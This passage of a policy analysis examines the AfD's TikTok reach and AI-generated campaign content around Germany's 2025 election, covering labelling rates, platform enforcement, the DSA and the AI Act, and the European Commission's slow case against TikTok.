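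Studies disagree on whether the AfD's videos got the most views. Polaris Research's *Love, Loathing, and Loyalty*, a study of over 20,000 political videos, puts the AfD first with 171 million plays, although the SPD posted more videos. Verwiebe and colleagues cite SPARTA, a monitoring project at the Bundeswehr University Munich, which found that the official accounts of the Left and the SPD had more views than the AfD's. The two projects may have covered different accounts or dates.

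### What is known about votes

According to the foreword to the Potsdam study, anyone who had watched how well the parties spread their content on Instagram and TikTok could have predicted the youngest voters' choices very well. The audit's TikTok figures only partly support this. The AfD and the Left were the top two parties both in feed appearances and in votes among people aged 18 to 24, though in reverse order. But the CDU/CSU won 13% of that age group's votes with under 5% of the appearances, while the BSW won 6% with over 8%.

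Even a perfect match between a party's reach on TikTok and its popularity among young people would not show that its videos won votes. Young people who already like a party may watch and share its videos, which leads TikTok to recommend them more widely.

The main statistical evidence cited by Jensen and colleagues comes from the political communication scholars Katjana Gattermann and Marina Tulin, who found that Germans who used TikTok were more likely to vote for the AfD in the 2024 European election, especially if they were young. The policy brief describes this as "clear evidence" that such a strategy can improve a party's chances. A correlation can't establish that, because people drawn to the AfD may spend more time on TikTok for other reasons. Gattermann and Tulin are more cautious in *Mit TikTok zum Wahlerfolg?* (2025), where they argue that the AfD benefits from TikTok only to a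 limited extent.

In DRI's feed test, 84% of the political videos TikTok showed to the user who liked AfD and BSW content matched those preferences. If real feeds work the same way, many views of pro-AfD videos come from people who already favor the party, which is one reason the benefit might be limited. The videos could still help the party by getting supporters to vote or by reaching the smaller number of undecided viewers.

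Jensen and colleagues cite experiments in which television and YouTube interviews with right-wing extremists moved viewers' attitudes towards the extremists' positions. Critical questions from the journalist weakened the effect but did not remove it. The policy brief assumes that TikTok clips work similarly. They might be more persuasive, since no journalist interrupts, or less, since a clip lasts seconds and competes with other videos in the feed. An experiment could test this by showing people the same pro-AfD message in an AI-generated clip, in a clip of real footage or not at all, and then comparing their views.

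## Labels, removals and enforcement under the Digital Services Act

Researchers have checked whether TikTok applied its own rules to pro-AfD videos, though nobody has shown that the videos won votes. ISD counted AI labels and reported far-right AI posts to the platforms. TikTok told ISD that the posts reported to it broke no rules. DRI reported accounts that posed as parties or politicians, and TikTok removed most of them.

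### How many posts had an AI label

Only 4% of the 883 far-right AI posts in ISD's collection had an AI label. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas found the highest rate on TikTok, at 14%, compared with 3% on Facebook, 2% on Instagram, under 1% on X and none on YouTube. The collection included about 200 posts from each platform except YouTube, so roughly 28 TikTok posts had labels, about seven in ten of all the labelled posts.

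Hiller and Maristany de las Casas don't say who added the labels. On TikTok, either the creator or the platform's automatic system could have added them. They write that the platforms had labelled none of the posts a month after ISD reported them, which suggests that most labels came from creators. But this finding may cover only the posts that ISD reported, not the whole collection.

TikTok's stricter policy may explain part of its lead. Of the bans that ISD lists for the five platforms, only TikTok's covers realistic AI scenes just for lacking a label. The mix of accounts may also matter. AfD accounts rarely disclosed their use of AI, and they made up a much smaller share of the TikTok sample than of the Facebook, Instagram and X samples. The TikTok figure also combines posts from before and after TikTok began labelling posts automatically.

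### What happened when ISD reported posts

ISD reported 192 of the posts it had studied on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok for breaking the platforms' guidelines. By 16 December 2024, the platforms had not removed, restricted or labelled any of them. Only TikTok replied, and it found no violation.

Hiller and Maristany de las Casas treat this as evidence that the platforms don't enforce their rules. Whether it is depends on which posts they reported, and they don't break down the 192 by platform or type. A finding of "no violation" would be wrong for a lifelike fake of a celebrity endorsing the AfD but correct for a painting of an eagle.

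Fifteen of the TikTok posts ISD had collected disappeared during the research, as did one from Facebook. None disappeared from the other three platforms. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas don't know why, and say the reason may be unrelated to AI. TikTok may have acted against hate speech or banned an account for something else. The 15 TikTok posts were probably either ones ISD had not reported or ones that disappeared after 16 December.

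### Faster action against impostor accounts

Democracy Reporting International (DRI) found that by 18 February 2025, five days before the vote, TikTok had removed 112 of the 138 accounts that DRI classed as "murky". TikTok removed 96 of these after DRI reported them and 16 on its own initiative. Giannaccini and colleagues later put the total at 127, including 111 removed after reports. The number removed on TikTok's own initiative was therefore still 16, or 12% of the 138 accounts.

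That 12% probably understates the share of impostor accounts TikTok catches, because DRI could only find accounts that were still online and so missed any that TikTok had deleted before its search.

TikTok publishes removal figures in its reports under the EU's code on disinformation. In its April 2025 report, it said that in 2024 it had removed six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). Such figures count secret, coordinated campaigns, so they are of little use for assessing how TikTok handles individual impostors or missing AI labels. Judging how well a company detects such campaigns also requires an estimate of how many it missed.

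The removals came late for many of the accounts. When DRI collected its data, the pro-AfD accounts had posted 10,074 videos and received 8.3 million likes in total. Twenty-seven had more than 5,000 followers, and one had 128,600. Forty-eight had posted their first video in 2024, so many had been active for months.

Impersonation is easier to judge than AI use. Moderators can compare a suspicious account with the politician's real one, but for an AI post they must work out how someone made it and whether viewers would believe it. The tests also took place at different times. ISD reported the posts in its test about a month before 16 December. DRI reported the accounts in its test in the final weeks of the campaign, after the European Commission had opened a case against TikTok over election risks. TikTok may have been more attentive by then.

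DRI wants stricter rules for creating political profiles. TikTok requires politicians and parties in the United States to verify their accounts, but verification is optional in the EU. Accounts that TikTok recognises as political can't advertise, raise funds or earn money from their videos, but these limits don't apply to undeclared accounts. Compulsory verification would make impostors easier to spot, but it wouldn't address missing AI labels.

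### Does the DSA require AI labels?

In their key findings, Hiller and Maristany de las Casas accuse platforms of failing to comply with a DSA "requirement to label certain AIGC" (AI-generated content). Later in the report, they write that Article 35(1)(k) of the DSA mentions labelling as a possible measure but "does not require" it. The later passage is correct. Article 35 lists labels only among the measures that platforms may choose, so leaving an AI video unlabelled does not by itself break the DSA.

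They also cite paragraph 39 of the Commission's election guidelines in support of labelling, but that paragraph is about AI tools, and the guidelines are only recommendations. They say that far-right groups benefit from platforms' lack of compliance with the AI Act, but the Act's rule on disclosing deepfakes did not yet apply, and it binds those who use AI to make a deepfake, not platforms that host it.

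A better case against TikTok would start from its own rule that creators must label realistic AI content. Article 14 of the DSA requires platforms to enforce their terms diligently, and Article 35 lists better enforcement among the possible measures against systemic risks. If TikTok had widely ignored its labelling rule during an election, the Commission could argue that it had failed to reduce a risk to the vote.

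The Commission would need to show that many realistic posts went unlabelled and that this created a systemic risk. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas point out that the DSA sets no threshold for what counts as systemic. Their 192 reports are too few, and too vaguely described, to prove or rule out either point.

Democracy Reporting International has a stronger legal argument about murky accounts, because Article 34 specifically requires platforms to consider inauthentic manipulation of their services. TikTok did eventually remove 92% of the accounts. The dispute is over whether a platform has taken "effective" measures if it mostly waits for outsiders to report impostors.

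### Which posts were realistic enough to need a label

Article 35(1)(k) covers only deceptive likenesses of existing people, places, objects or events. TikTok's rule on realistic scenes or people also covers people who don't exist. The table shows how both rules would apply to some of the material from before the election. No regulator has ruled on these examples, so the answers are interpretations of the two rules.

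| Content | Covered by Article 35(1)(k)? | Label needed under TikTok's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Painted eagle guarding Germany | No | No |
| Obvious caricature of a politician | No | No |
| Lifelike portrait of an invented AfD voter | Doubtful, since the person doesn't exist | Yes |
| Real march with AI-generated chants | Yes | Probably |
| AI-generated song calling for votes for the AfD | Not unless it imitates a real voice | Probably not |

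Some images are hard to classify under the two texts. An official AfD account posted an AI image of a smiling man with a stack of cash, beside the claim that a "Syrian" had collected €13,000 a month from the state. The man does not exist, but viewers could mistake the image for a photograph of the person in the claim. It would then falsely appear to show a real event, so Article 35(1)(k) might cover it.

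The march videos are a clearer case. TikTok's policy, as quoted by Hiller and Maristany de las Casas, bans synthetic media that combines video and audio in a way that may mislead people about real events. Adding AI-made chants to footage of an anti-AfD protest does this. Under this wording, an AI label would not have made the videos acceptable.

ISD's 14% therefore doesn't measure how many TikTok creators followed the rule, because many of the posts may not have needed a label. If all 200 posts were realistic, 14% complied, but if only 50 were and all 28 labels were on those, 56% did. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas don't say how many were realistic, and the eagles and idealised Germans common in their collection suggest that many were not.

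Although it didn't cover TikTok, the Instagram study of the last six weeks gives better evidence that realistic AI images went unlabelled. Most of the AI images it found looked like photographs, and none had a label.

### Satire and political speech

There are good reasons not to demand a label on every AI image in a campaign. Voters can tell without one that a picture of government ministers as homeless people isn't real, and cartoonists have always exaggerated. If regulators pressed TikTok to act quickly against anything that might deceive, moderators would have to decide within hours what counts as a joke. They would probably delete some legitimate political speech, and the mistakes would fall mainly on the parties that use AI most, which in Germany meant an opposition party. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas note that lawyers have made a related criticism of the AI Act, because its wording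 leaves the line between a deepfake and a work of art to subjective judgement.

A label restricts speech much less than deletion does, though, and the AI Act reflects this by requiring creators to disclose deepfakes even in satire and art. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas describe such works as exceptions to the disclosure rule, but Article 50(4) only relaxes how creators disclose the deepfake, so that the disclosure doesn't spoil the work.

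After the election, ISD and its partners went further, arguing in ISD's *Assessment of Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* that parties must clearly disclose any use of AI in an electoral context. This rule would be simple to apply because nobody would have to judge whether content looks realistic. But it would put the same notice on an AI-generated painting of an eagle as on a realistic fake crowd, and viewers might learn to ignore it.

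Labels also don't address some of the harm in ISD's collection. AI-generated "paintings" mocked the appearance of two politicians, Ricarda Lang of the Greens and Nancy Faeser of the SPD. Nobody would mistake these pictures for photographs, so a label wouldn't inform viewers or make the pictures less demeaning. Whether they break a platform's rules on harassment or hate speech doesn't depend on how they were made.

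### What the regulators did

The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's telecoms regulator and national coordinator for the DSA, ran a stress test with large platforms before the election. A stress test shows how companies say they would handle a problem but doesn't check how they treated real posts. The agency had limited power over TikTok because the company's EU base is in Ireland and the Commission enforces the rules on systemic risk for the largest platforms.

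The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024. The case arose from Romania's presidential election, in which Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, won the first round on 24 November. The constitutional court annulled the result on 6 December after intelligence reports of manipulation on TikTok.

According to the European Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), the case covers the risk that people exploit TikTok's recommender system through coordinated fake activity or automation, and TikTok's policy on political advertising and paid political content. The Commission is also looking into whether TikTok took account of the regional and linguistic features of national elections. The announcement doesn't mention AI-generated content or labels.

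The case involves Germany only indirectly. On 5 December 2024, the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data on election risks for all national elections in the EU between 24 November 2024 and 31 March 2025, including Germany's. Investigators can therefore ask for records of how TikTok handled that campaign. The murky accounts that DRI identified would fit the case much better than the unlabelled posts that ISD found, since the Commission is investigating coordinated inauthentic activity.

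### An open case after almost two years

The investigation was still ongoing in October 2026. That month, according to DailyBusiness.ro, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission was asking TikTok for a large amount of information and that other European elections might provide further evidence. TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission has sent TikTok several sets of preliminary findings since the case began, but on other subjects:

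- May 2025: advertising transparency, as Computer Weekly's *European Commission TikToks addictive design breaches EU law* notes. The Commission accepted commitments from TikTok that December.
- October 2025: researchers' access to public data, which DRI had found too difficult to use.
- February 2026: addictive design, such as the European Commission's objection to "infinite scroll".
- July 2026: the safety of minors' accounts, according to IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority.
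- November 2026: the For You feed's "rabbit holes" of videos on subjects such as sadness and body image, which the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* treats as a danger to mental health.

The European Commission's list of enforcement actions, updated on 6 November 2026, contains no step specifically about pro-AfD AI content. It also includes DSA cases that have ended in fines.

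| Case | Opened | First preliminary findings | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | After 7 months | €120 million, December 2025 |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | After 15 months | €550 million, July 2026 |
| Temu | October 2024 | After 9 months | €200 million, May 2026 |
| TikTok (elections) | December 2024 | None after 22 months | None |

The election case is slow by this measure, but the Commission also took almost two years to issue its findings on addictive design, in an investigation that IT-Online, a technology news site, says was opened on 19 February 2024. The DSA sets no deadline for such investigations, and it may be harder to prove that manipulation endangered an election than to show that a shop sold illegal goods.

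Two Romanian members of the European Parliament, Vlad Voiculescu and Dan Barna, called the Commission's slowness "a danger to democracy", according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). They objected that in 2026 the Commission was still collecting data about elections held in 2024 and 2025. In *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, Albert (2024) had seen the case as a test of two speeds of enforcement, one for careful work on systemic risks and one for a hurried political response to a crisis. The Commission opened the case just 23 days after the Romanian vote, but then continued at the slower speed.

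Although its election proceedings against TikTok have been slow, the Commission credits them with leading the company to detect and label political accounts better, Romania Insider reports. These labels identify accounts belonging to a politician or party. They could help users recognise an impostor, but they don't show whether a video is AI-generated.

### AI labels since the election

TikTok also extended its AI labelling in November 2025, when it announced invisible watermarks for videos made with its own AI tools and for uploads that carry Content Credentials. These watermarks are harder to lose than ordinary metadata, which can disappear when someone edits or re-uploads a file. They could help with the re-uploaded clips that AfD supporters relied on, but not with videos made with another company's tool and uploaded without credentials. TikTok put AI notices on the invented protest videos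 of September 2026, so it now labels at least some deceptive political content.

The AI Act's duty to disclose deepfakes has applied since 2 August 2026. It binds "deployers", meaning any person or organisation using an AI system under its own authority. That definition is broad enough to include a party or an advertising agency that makes a deepfake for a campaign, although Hiller and Maristany de las Casas object that the Act never mentions political parties.

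The definition leaves out people who use AI for "personal non-professional activity". An AfD supporter who makes a fake rally video at home for no pay may therefore have no duty under the Act to disclose the use of AI, while someone who makes the same video as a business probably does. TikTok's own labelling rule applies to both.
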